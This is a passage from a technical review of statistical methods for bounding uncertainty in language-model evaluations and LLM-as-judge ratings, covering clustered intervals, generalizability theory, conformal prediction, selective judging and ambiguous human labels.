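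Researchers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same scenarios and analysing the difference on each one. If both models' verdict probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% probability then takes about 727 scenarios. With 50 scenarios, the smallest difference detectable with the same probability is about 11 points. Miller's figures for the 3-point example are a variance reduction of one third and 969 questions, but they contain an arithmetic error.

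Miller's intervals rely on the bell-curve approximation, so they need many independent clusters. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of clustered questions, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true value less often than stated. They offer a Bayesian alternative in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, but its intervals depend on the form assumed for that distribution.

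The Hoeffding interval for the 50 scenario averages requires no minimum number of scenarios and no assumption about the shape of their distribution. In the example with $\rho = 0.5$, it is almost twice as wide as the clustered interval, which is about ±0.10. The Hoeffding interval is very wide for small surveys. Huang's comparisons used at most eighteen dilemmas, and the Hoeffding margin for eighteen scenarios is ±0.32. The betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also work on scenario averages and are usually narrower than Hoeffding's.

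Software for these calculations is now easy to find. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole scenarios together with all their answers. According to Chandrahas, though, the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the model with the higher figure better. Official guidance has also moved towards explicit statistical models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses regression models to estimate each question's difficulty and split the variance of the scores among its sources.

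### Fixed lists and random samples

The NIST report also distinguishes two quantities that a single test score can estimate. According to a summary in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

The distinction changes which margin is right in the opening example. If the researcher wants to know only how the model responds on average to these 50 scenarios, the scenarios are fixed and the only randomness is in the model's sampling. Given the scenario, the first answer about the dying mother does not change the probabilities for the second, so all 1,000 answers are independent. Their verdict probabilities differ, but Hoeffding's inequality does not require them to be equal. The margin of ±0.043 is therefore valid for the average over these 50 scenarios,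 but not for scenarios in general.

A researcher who picked the scenarios by hand can make only the narrower claim with a guarantee. The formulas assume that the questions resemble random draws from Miller's hypothetical super-population, but they provide no test of that assumption. If someone chose 50 dilemmas because they were famous or divisive, a clustered standard error applies to an imaginary population of equally famous or divisive dilemmas. Drawing 50 scenarios at random from the 680 high-ambiguity ones in MoralChoice would support a claim about all 680, but no wider claim.

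Researchers face the same choice with wordings. MoralChoice uses six, which we can treat as a fixed list. If a researcher puts every sampled scenario to the model in all six wordings and weights them equally, each scenario has one average between 0 and 1. With 50 scenarios, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of ±0.19 for the average of these values over the whole population of scenarios. The wordings add no further uncertainty, because the target is defined as an average over those six.

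But if the six wordings stand for all the reasonable ways of asking, they are a sample of only six, and adding scenarios does not make up for having so few. A template that pushes the model towards "no" shifts all 50 scenario averages in the same direction, so the averages are no longer independent estimates of the wider target. Even if the six wordings were a random sample, Hoeffding's formula with $n = 6$ would give ±0.55, which is useless for a probability because the interval is wider than the range from 0 to 1.

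Repeating one prompt can't show how much a model's scores depend on wording. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains that repeated answers to a fixed prompt measure only sampling noise. In an early pilot, Zhu had a model score 20 texts twice and got identical scores, which would count as perfect reliability in a test of repeatability. Zhu then simulated a judge that always gives the same score to the same prompt but changes its scores with the phrasing. With 210 texts and three phrasings, the estimated variance due to phrasing averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, about as large as the variance itself, so any single study was very imprecise.

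### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory is a method for working out how many wordings, models and repetitions a study needs. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and language testers have long used it to study human examiners. The theory treats each rating as the sum of an overall mean, separate effects for the scenario, the wording and the model, effects for their combinations, and a remainder that differs from run to run. The researcher estimates the variance of each effect in a first study, then uses those variances to predict how precise other designs would be.

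In the notation below, $S$, $W$ and $M$ stand for scenarios, wordings and models, $R$ for the variation between runs, and $n$ for the number of each. The variance $\sigma^2_W$ is large if some wordings draw harsher ratings for every scenario. The variance $\sigma^2_{SW}$ is large if a change of wording alters which scenarios receive the harshest ratings. If the researcher only wants to rank the scenarios, the error variance of a scenario's average rating is

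$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{SW}}{n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SM}}{n_M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SWM}}{n_W n_M} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n_W n_M n_R}$$

If the level of the ratings matters too, effects that shift all the scenarios together also count as error:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \sigma^2_{\text{rel}} + \frac{\sigma^2_W}{n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_M}{n_M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{WM}}{n_W n_M}$$

Two coefficients measure the share of observed variance that reflects real differences between scenarios. The generalizability coefficient is $G = \sigma^2_S / (\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{\text{rel}})$, and the dependability coefficient $\Phi$ is the same ratio with $\sigma^2_{\text{abs}}$ in place of $\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}$.

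Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example in a tutorial for applied linguists. Three models rate 120 requests written by learners of English for how appropriate they are, on a scale from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs each. Kishore simulated all 7,200 ratings, so the numbers illustrate the method and do not describe any real model. Agreement between runs of the same prompt was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most studies would take as a sign of excellent reliability. Kishore's projections for different designs show how little that agreement guarantees:

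| Wordings | Models | Runs | Ratings per request | $G$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Running each of four wordings once gives a more reliable result, with fewer runs, than running one wording five times. Adding models helps most in this example because the largest source of error was the models' disagreement about which requests were better. However, averaging over models makes sense only if the researcher wants a rating that does not depend on the model. A researcher studying the values of one model has to rely on more wordings.

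The coefficients describe how well a study distinguishes between scenarios. To find the uncertainty of the average over all of them, we can use the same variances, and the result is more worrying. Leaving differences between models aside, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_S}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma^2_W}{n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SW}}{n_S n_W} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{n_S n_W n_R}$$

The number of scenarios, $n_S$, does not appear in the second term. In Kishore's example, sampling 120 requests contributes about 0.009 to the variance, while using a single wording contributes 0.053, about six times as much. The standard error is about 0.25 points on the scale, but a researcher who ignored wording would report 0.10.

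These calculations depend on estimates of the variances, which are poor when there are only a few wordings. With four wordings, Kishore's 95% interval for $\sigma^2_W$ runs from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts check that they mean the same thing. Even then, the method helps in planning a study but does not give a distribution-free bound.

The coefficients also depend on the choice of scenarios. If the variance in quality among Kishore's requests had been a quarter as large, the first $G$ in the table would fall from 0.74 to 0.41 with no change in the models or wordings. Zhu found the same dependence in a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of texts. That coefficient was 0.522 for verdicts by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same texts. In simulations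 with a fixed error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the texts varied. A study of value judgements should therefore report the variances, or an interval for the average, alongside any reliability coefficient.

Averaging over wordings and models cannot remove an error that they all share. Kishore built a preference for longer requests into the simulated models, and none of the reliability figures revealed it. Hardy and Kim (2026) found a similar problem with real data in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 models rate the quality of teaching in transcripts of school mathematics lessons, and the models agreed with each other more than with expert raters. When Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned, the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so changing the model and prompt would have left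 most of it.

### Certificates over a stated distribution of prompts

A researcher can avoid the problem of clustering by drawing a fresh prompt for every observation. This requires a program that precisely defines the population of prompts and can generate as many as needed. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing such programs. One of its examples tests for counterfactual bias, a difference between a model's responses to prompts that are identical except for a detail such as the gender of the person mentioned.

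In that example, the model completes the same text about an engineer in two prompts, one with a male engineer and one with a female engineer. The program adds the same randomly assembled opening to the start of both prompts. An automatic classifier then checks whether the two responses differ in a biased way, and each pair counts as one observation, either biased or unbiased. Every new pair gets a new random opening, so the observations are independent and have the same probability of being unbiased, as the Clopper–Pearson interval requires. The program specifies 1,000 observations and 95% confidence.

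The published bounds for this kind of test come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which computed a separate certificate for each of 250 sentences about professions, using 50 observations per certificate. The bounds on the probability of an unbiased pair averaged 0.92 to 1.0 for GPT-4 when the openings were random strings. When the openings combined instructions meant to get around safety training, the bounds averaged 0.80 to 0.96 for GPT-4, 0.92 to 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.22 to 0.42 for the small open model Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's responses had been unbiased every time without an added opening. These models are now old, but the large drop for Mistral-7B shows how strongly a certificate depends on the distribution of prompts.

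Each certificate is also imprecise because it uses only 50 observations. Even if all 50 pairs are unbiased, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.93 to 1, so the best results in the paper could come from a model that is never biased or one that is biased one time in twenty. The averages summarise 250 separate intervals, but the averages are not 95% intervals themselves. The bounds apply to the classifier's verdicts, which matched human perceptions of bias in 76% of cases. A model that refused to answer both prompts usually counted as unbiased.

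The same design would work for moral verdicts. A program could draw a scenario and a wording from a stated distribution, send the prompt once, record the verdict, then repeat with a new draw. The Clopper–Pearson interval would then cover the average over both scenarios and wordings, with no need to estimate $\rho$ or any variance. For a model that keeps to the rule about half the time, 1,000 answers collected this way would give a margin of about ±0.03. Asking about 50 scenarios 20 times each would take the same number of answers.

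## How does conformal prediction bound the error of a model's ratings?

The intervals described so far bound a model's own behaviour, such as how often it labels an act as wrong. Suppose instead that people have rated a few hundred items and a researcher uses a model in place of human raters for a million more. The researcher wants to know how far the model's score for a new item might be from the rating people would give it, which repeating the prompt can't show.

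Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, bounds the error of a model's ratings using the size of the model's errors on items that people have already rated.

### From past errors to an interval

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. The researcher first fixes the model, the prompt and the settings, then collects a calibration set of $n$ items that both people and the model have rated. For each item, the researcher computes a nonconformity score, usually the absolute difference between the model's score $\hat{y}_i$ and the human rating $y_i$:

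$$s_i = |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

The researcher sorts these errors and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the model scores a new item $\hat{y}_{n+1}$, the prediction interval for the human rating runs from $\hat{y}_{n+1} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y}_{n+1} + \hat{q}$.

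Suppose that people and a model have rated 19 messages for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the model's three largest errors are 2.2, 2.6 and 3.8. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest of the 19 errors is 2.6. If the model rates a new message 6.0, the 90% prediction interval for the human rating runs from 3.4 to 8.6.

The proof that this works is short and needs no facts about the model. Call the error on the new item $s_{n+1}$. If the 19 old items and the new one are exchangeable, their 20 errors are exchangeable too, because the researcher computed every error by the same fixed rule. Sort all 20 errors. If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if at least 18 of the old errors are smaller, which puts it in position 19 or 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, so the interval contains the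 human rating with a probability of 90%. In general,

$$\mathbb{P}(s_{n+1} \le \hat{q}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$, so the method wastes little.

The "+1" in the formula for $k$ counts the new item along with the calibration items. With ten calibration errors, the ordinary 90th percentile is the ninth smallest, which would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the tenth smallest and gives 10/11, or 91%. The formula also determines how many calibration items the method needs. With the example's 19 errors, $k$ would be 20 at 99% coverage, so the only valid interval is the whole scale. A narrower interval requires at least 99 items.

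Conformal prediction does not guarantee narrow intervals. If the model assigned its scores at random, the intervals would still be valid but very wide. The proof requires the researcher to fix the model and prompt without looking at the calibration errors. Someone who tries ten prompts on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest errors will get a threshold that is too low, because those errors are small partly by luck.

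The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, so the coverage from a single small set may be well below it. If the items are independent draws and there are no ties, the true coverage of intervals built from 19 errors varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. About one such set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 800 calibration items, the standard deviation is about one point.

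### Nine methods tested on text ratings

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested conformal intervals on language models that rate the quality of text, a common use in which the model is called a judge. The human ratings came from three sources. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of news articles, and DialSumm contains 1,400 summaries of dialogues. In both, three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the original, coherence, fluency and relevance. The target was the average of their ratings, which may not be the right target when people disagree. The third source, ROSCOE, has human ratings of the overall quality of step-by-step reasoning on four tasks, with only about 200 items per task.

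The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Sheng and colleagues chose models that give a probability for each possible rating. These probabilities distinguish a judge that puts nearly all its probability on 4 from one that splits it between 3 and 5, though both may output a 4. Statistical tests on the summary data showed that the size of the errors varied from item to item, so a single threshold would make some intervals needlessly wide and others too narrow.

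The study compared nine conformal methods, all of which try to adapt the interval to each item. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) learns to predict a low and a high value for the item's human rating, then widens or narrows that range by a threshold computed from the calibration items. An asymmetric version calibrates the two ends separately. CHR and R2CCP divide the scale into small bins and estimate how likely the human rating is to fall in each. LVD gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new one. Two "boosted" methods train a correction that makes the intervals narrower. The remaining two, designed for ordered categories, start at the judge's most probable rating and add neighbouring ratings until their total probability is high enough.

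Sheng and colleagues tested each method with a target of 90% coverage. They randomly split the data in half 30 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and averaged the results. The table gives the average width and coverage of the intervals for GPT-4o mini on two of the SummEval criteria and two of the reasoning tasks. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so an interval of width 4 covers the whole scale and gives no information.

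| Method | SummEval consistency | SummEval coherence | CosmosQA reasoning | e-SNLI reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 1.15 / 94% | 2.87 / 93% | 3.53 / 95% | 3.04 / 97% |
| Asymmetric CQR | 1.25 / 95% | 2.91 / 94% | 3.90 / 99% | 2.87 / 97% |
| CHR | 0.67 / 89% | 2.41 / 83% | 2.54 / 73% | 1.36 / 72% |
| LVD | 1.01 / 92% | 2.73 / 90% | 3.10 / 84% | 2.17 / 86% |
| Boosted CQR | 1.01 / 88% | 2.73 / 88% | 3.15 / 80% | 1.82 / 80% |
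| Boosted LCP | 0.76 / 89% | 2.67 / 87% | 3.60 / 84% | 1.88 / 81% |
| R2CCP | 0.69 / 91% | 2.62 / 90% | 2.96 / 86% | 1.75 / 84% |

R2CCP came closest to the target coverage on the summaries without producing very wide intervals. Its coverage was between 89.4% and 90.9% across the three judges and SummEval's four criteria. The widths depended heavily on the criterion. An interval 0.69 wide for consistency is narrow enough to be useful, but one 2.62 wide for coherence covers nearly two thirds of the scale.

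As a human baseline, Sheng and colleagues took one of the three raters at random as the judge and built an interval for the average of all three. On SummEval, this interval was 0.67 wide for consistency and 2.00 for coherence, while R2CCP with GPT-4o mini had widths of 0.62 and 2.65 in a comparable run. The comparison favours the human rater, whose own rating is part of the average. The human interval for coherence was still wide, so the wide coherence intervals partly reflect how much people differ.

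Randomly splitting one data set makes the calibration and test items exchangeable. When Sheng and colleagues instead calibrated on SummEval and tested on DialSumm, R2CCP's coverage of the consistency ratings fell to between 18% and 24%, depending on the judge.

### Why coverage fell short on the reasoning tasks

On the reasoning tasks, only two of the seven methods in the table, both versions of CQR, reached the 90% coverage target, and their intervals spanned most of the scale. CHR's coverage fell as low as 56% with a different prompt. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets were too small for good calibration, and found that R2CCP's coverage rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew.

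The rank argument holds for any sample size. A small calibration set makes coverage vary more between splits but doesn't lower the average. With about 100 items each for calibration and testing, coverage in a single split would typically differ from 90% by about four points. The average over 30 splits would typically differ by less than one point, so chance can't explain an average of 73%.

A more likely cause is that most of these methods fit a model to human ratings before computing any errors. The proof requires separate items for fitting and calibration, but Sheng and colleagues describe only a two-way split into calibration and test halves. If a method is fitted and calibrated on the same items, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new items, and the threshold will be too low. In the extreme case, a method that memorised all 100 calibration ratings would have a threshold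 of zero and almost never cover a new rating. Such overfitting is worst in small samples, which would explain why coverage improved with more data. Overfitting would also explain why CHR covered only 83% of the coherence ratings in SummEval, even though it had 800 calibration items.

LVD's weighted threshold also leaves out the "+1" for the new item. If only ten calibration items are similar enough to the new one to count, and they count equally, LVD uses the ninth smallest error, and coverage drops to about 82%.

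The two methods for ordered categories did much worse, even on the large data sets. On SummEval, their coverage ranged from 14% to 91%.

Sheng and colleagues' remedy was to round the ends of each interval to ratings that can actually occur. Suppose the possible ratings are whole numbers and the interval runs from 2.2 to 3.9. It contains only one possible rating, 3. Rounding the ends to 2 and 4 adds two more, so coverage can only rise. Rounding an end inwards to the nearest possible rating loses nothing, because no possible rating lies in the part that it removes. (For the summaries, the possible ratings were multiples of a third, since each was an average of three whole numbers.)

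Rounding raised coverage in nearly every setting. For LVD on e-SNLI with the Qwen judge, coverage went from 86% to 95.5% with no change in average width. Width is a poor measure of the precision lost, though. Rounding an interval of 2.4 to 4.4 gives 2 to 4, which is exactly as wide but contains three whole-number ratings instead of two. Rounding also doesn't restore a guarantee, because the proof that coverage stays above 90% assumes that it was at least 90% before. After rounding, CHR still covered only 79% to 87% of the ratings on the reasoning tasks with the main prompt.

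A more reliable remedy is to recalibrate the finished intervals, however they were built, on items not used to build them. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) uses this step when combining several judges. The method computes a conformal interval for each judge, then averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, giving more weight to judges with a better record. On a held-out tenth of the data, it measures how far each human rating falls outside the combined interval, and uses the conformal threshold for those distances to adjust both ends. By the rank argument, the final intervals should cover at least 90% of human ratings on average, even if the held-out tenth contains only 20 items.

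Liu's published results do not fit this guarantee. They come from the same data sets, judges and methods as Sheng and colleagues' study, and the single-judge figures are identical. For CHR on CosmosQA, the combined intervals covered only 74.0% of the ratings. The three judges separately covered 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%, an average of 74.1%. Nearly all the other multi-judge figures are also close to plain averages of the single-judge ones, which recalibration would not produce. The method is sound in theory, but these figures do not show that it works in practice.

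### Do wide sets identify unreliable ratings?

If the width of an interval showed how far to trust each individual rating, a researcher could accept the ratings with narrow intervals and send the others to people. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, propose exactly this. They took 30 SummEval articles with eight summaries each and had four models rate all 240 summaries from 1 to 5 on the same four criteria. They rounded the average human rating to a whole number, used the plain absolute error as the nonconformity score, and averaged over 20 random splits. (The splits mix summaries of the same article, so the guarantee would not automatically extend to new articles.)

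Each summary gets a set of whole-number ratings. At a target of 90%, coverage was at least 90% for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. The average set contained 2.8 to 3.2 of the five possible ratings for relevance, 3.0 to 4.5 for coherence, 4.5 to 5.0 for consistency and 4.8 to 5.0 for fluency, so the fluency sets excluded almost no ratings.

Gupta and Kumar pooled 1,918 observations and found a correlation of 0.576 between the size of a rating's prediction set and the judge's actual error. They recommend trusting a rating if its set contains at most two values, and considering human review if it contains all five.

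However, their method uses the same threshold for every summary that a judge rates on a given criterion. Once the data have fixed that threshold, the size of the set depends only on the rating the judge gave, and it varies only because the scale stops at 1 and 5:

| Judge's rating | Set size, threshold 1 | Set size, threshold 2 | Set size, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 or 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
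| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 1, a rating of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4}, while a rating of 5 gives only {4, 5}, because there is no 6. The rule to trust sets of at most two values therefore amounts to trusting the judge whenever it gives a 1 or a 5. Two summaries that both receive a 3 get identical sets, even if one is easy to rate and the other is very hard. (A threshold of zero would make every set a single value, but the judges were not accurate enough for that.)

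The pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between criteria. By construction, criteria on which a judge makes larger errors get larger thresholds and therefore larger sets. Within each criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Even the 0.34 may have little to do with difficulty. If people give nearly every summary a 5 for consistency, a judge's rating of 5 will usually be right and a rating of 3 will usually be two points off, so larger sets will go with larger errors.

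Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tended to give large sets to the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the criteria. They concluded that set size measures how hard a summary is to rate. But set size depends only on the rating, so this agreement shows only that the judges tended to give middling ratings to the same summaries.

As further support, they had the judges compare the summaries in pairs and looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Between a third and two thirds of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and criterion. They report that the criteria with the most cycles also had the widest sets. Averaged over the four judges, the share of articles with a cycle was 58% for fluency, 50% for consistency, 48% for relevance and 45% for coherence. These averages, based on 30 articles per judge,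 support the claim only weakly.

Prediction sets can be large even when a criterion is not hard to predict. On fluency, GPT-4o mini's sets contained 4.99 of the five ratings on average in Gupta and Kumar's study, but R2CCP's intervals for the same model and criterion were only 0.92 wide in Sheng and colleagues' study. This may be because GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores were typically about two points away from the human ratings in Sheng and colleagues' data. Any interval centred on the raw score therefore has to be wide, whereas R2CCP first learned from the human ratings how to correct the scores.

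But the narrow intervals don't show that GPT-4o mini judges fluency well either. The midpoints of R2CCP's intervals had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human ratings. Nearly all the summaries are fluent, as Gupta and Kumar point out, so a method could produce narrow intervals by predicting a high rating every time. The same could happen with moral scenarios if people find almost all of them clearly wrong. A researcher can check for this by computing a conformal interval that ignores the model's score and always predicts the same rating. If that interval is just as narrow, the model's score did not help narrow the original intervals.

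### Letting the model skip the hard cases

Instead of giving an interval for every item, a model can answer only when it is likely to agree with people, and leave the rest to human raters. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version of this for judges that compare two texts, with a guarantee for the answers that the judge does give. If $\hat{y}$ is the judge's preference, $y$ the preference of most human raters, and $c$ the judge's confidence, the aim is to find a threshold $\lambda$ such that

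$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{y} = y \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

To find the threshold, the method starts with a very strict one and counts how often the accepted answers in a calibration set differ from people's answers. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, using the same binomial reasoning as the Clopper–Pearson interval. As long as the bound stays below $\alpha$, the method relaxes the threshold a little and repeats the test. It doesn't need a Bonferroni correction because it fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure.

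Establishing at least 90% agreement with 90% confidence requires at most five disagreements among 100 accepted answers. Ten would be too many, because the true disagreement rate could easily be higher than the observed 10%. If there are no disagreements, 22 accepted answers are enough.

This guarantee is stronger in one respect than split conformal prediction's, which holds on average over calibration sets. If the researcher asks for 90% confidence in Jung and colleagues' procedure, at most one calibration set in ten produces a threshold that misses the target.

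The confidence measure determines how many items the judge can answer. Jung and colleagues found that models' own probabilities overestimated human agreement. They instead prompted the model five times, each time with example preferences from a different human rater, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on summaries of Reddit posts, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 0.20 to 0.04. To save money, they also arranged three models in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answers first. If it is not confident enough, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if needed, to GPT-4-turbo.

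The researchers tested the cascade on the Reddit summaries 1,000 times, with 500 calibration comparisons each time and a target of 90% agreement. It answered 55.7% of the comparisons on average and met the target in 90.8% of the runs. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it had to answer every comparison. When they chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed rate of disagreement, without a confidence bound, it answered slightly more comparisons (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of the runs. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the cascade achieved over 80% agreement while answering 79.1% of the comparisons.

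A later method, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), is designed to answer more of the items. It runs the judge on each pair of texts in both orders, averages the two probabilities, and uses the entropy of this average as the uncertainty score. If a judge prefers a text with probability 0.95 when it comes first but only 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.70, and the method treats the judgement as uncertain.

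SCOPE then chooses the loosest threshold at which the accepted calibration answers satisfy

$$\text{errors} - \alpha \times \text{accepted answers} \le -1$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, this allows nine errors in 100 accepted answers, compared with five in Jung and colleagues' example. Badshah and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 2,000 comparisons with four open models, averaging over 1,000 random splits. In every case, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted answers were wrong. The share of comparisons answered ranged from 25% for the smallest model on the MT-Bench benchmark to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on the RewardBench benchmark.

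These averages are good evidence for the method on such data, but the general guarantee does not hold as stated. Badshah and colleagues state a theorem that, for exchangeable data, the error rate among accepted answers is at most $\alpha$. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, however certain it appears, any threshold gives an error rate of 20% among accepted answers. But in more than 10% of calibration sets, the ten answers with the lowest uncertainty are all correct by luck. That is enough to satisfy the condition for $\alpha = 0.1$, so SCOPE accepts some new answers, and 20% of them are wrong.

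The proof wrongly treats the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items after the threshold is chosen. SCOPE picks the threshold to suit the calibration items, without using the new item. In the benchmarks, the uncertainty score helped separate right answers from wrong ones and there were 1,000 calibration items, so the problem was unlikely to show up. Jung and colleagues' stricter rule is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee for a judge of unknown quality.

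### From text quality to value judgements

In nearly all of these tests, models rate the quality of summaries, reasoning or chatbot replies. These ratings are value judgements in a broad sense, but they are far from moral questions about killing or promises. Badshah and colleagues came closer with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences between harmful and safe responses. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 2,000 comparisons. Their uncertainty score separated correct judgements from incorrect ones better than the alternatives in nearly every test, by up to 4.1 points on a 100-point measure.

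Split conformal prediction would work for moral ratings without any change in the mathematics. A researcher would draw scenarios at random from the population of interest, have people and the model rate how wrong each act is, and compute the threshold as before. Most of the work would be collecting the human ratings. Sauter and Schirmer collected human judgements on 20 scenarios, enough to calibrate on 19 and predict the twentieth but too few to check whether the coverage is 90%.

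Selective judging would probably leave the most contested dilemmas to people. Jung and colleagues found that their judges tended to abstain on comparisons that people also considered subjective. If a model declined to answer every question about assisted dying, a 90% guarantee for the scenarios it did judge could be true and still reveal little about its judgement on that topic.

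## What does an interval cover when people disagree about the right judgement?

Suppose ten people read a scenario, and six call the act wrong while four call it acceptable. A researcher who wants a 90% coverage guarantee for "the human judgement" of such scenarios first has to define that judgement.

Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong. If the target is the majority verdict, the set {wrong} is enough. If the target is the verdict of one person picked at random, {wrong} contains it only 60% of the time, so reaching 90% coverage for this scenario requires a set with both verdicts. If the target is the share of people who call the act wrong, the researcher needs a range of numbers that contains 0.6.

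Ratings on a scale raise the same problem. If six people rate an act 5 for wrongness and the other four rate it 1, the average is 3.4. An interval from 3 to 4 covers the average but none of the ten ratings.

Conformal coverage is an average over scenarios, so a 90% guarantee for a random person's verdict does not ensure that the set for every contested scenario contains both verdicts. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the scenarios and split 60/40 on the rest. Sets that contain only the majority verdict would cover a random person's verdict 80% of the time. Adding the minority verdict in half of the contested scenarios raises this to 90%, but the sets for the other contested scenarios still contain only a verdict that 40% of people reject.

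### Why voted labels make the sets too small

Ordinary conformal prediction needs one known outcome for each calibration item. When several people have judged an item, researchers often keep the majority label and discard the rest. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues showed in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) that this produces overconfident prediction sets. They distinguish voted coverage, how often a set contains the majority label, from aggregated coverage, how often it contains a label drawn in proportion to the raters' opinions.

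Prediction sets can cover the majority verdict more often than they cover a random person's verdict. Suppose people split 60/40 between two verdicts on every scenario, and the model correctly gives the majority verdict a probability of 0.6. Let the nonconformity score be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to a verdict. If the calibration labels are majority votes, every calibration score is 0.4, so the threshold is also 0.4. The minority verdict scores 0.6, so every set excludes it. The sets then cover the majority verdict every time but a random person's verdict only 60% of the time. We can't detect this gap from the calibration data, because the vote has removed every dissenting verdict.

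Stutz and colleagues' main test used 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. The researchers turned these rankings into a probability for each condition, giving second-ranked conditions half the weight of first-ranked ones, third-ranked conditions a third, and so on. They set the target coverage at 73% to match how often their classifier's top three guesses included the voted condition.

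Sets calibrated on voted labels had an aggregated coverage of only about 62%, and some left out conditions that the dermatologists had thought highly plausible. Closing the coverage gap increased the average set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

### Drawing several labels for each item

The simplest repair is to pick one rater's label at random for each calibration item. The calibration labels then come from the same process as the label of a random future rater, so the ordinary guarantee of $1-\alpha$ coverage applies. But the threshold depends on which raters were picked, so coverage can vary a lot from one draw to the next.

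Stutz and colleagues proposed Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which reduces this luck by drawing $m$ labels for each of the $n$ items (they used $m = 10$) and computing one threshold from all $mn$ scores. In the 60/40 example, about 40% of the scores would now be 0.6, so the 90% threshold would rise to 0.6 and every set would contain both verdicts.

The usual proof no longer works because ten labels for one item are not ten separate items. Stutz and colleagues therefore used p-values. A candidate verdict's p-value is the share of scores, including the candidate's, that are at least as large as the candidate's score. Keeping every verdict whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$ gives the ordinary conformal set, and the true verdict's p-value is $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$. Drawing $m$ labels per item amounts to $m$ rounds of calibration, each with its own p-value, and using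 the pooled threshold amounts to averaging those p-values.

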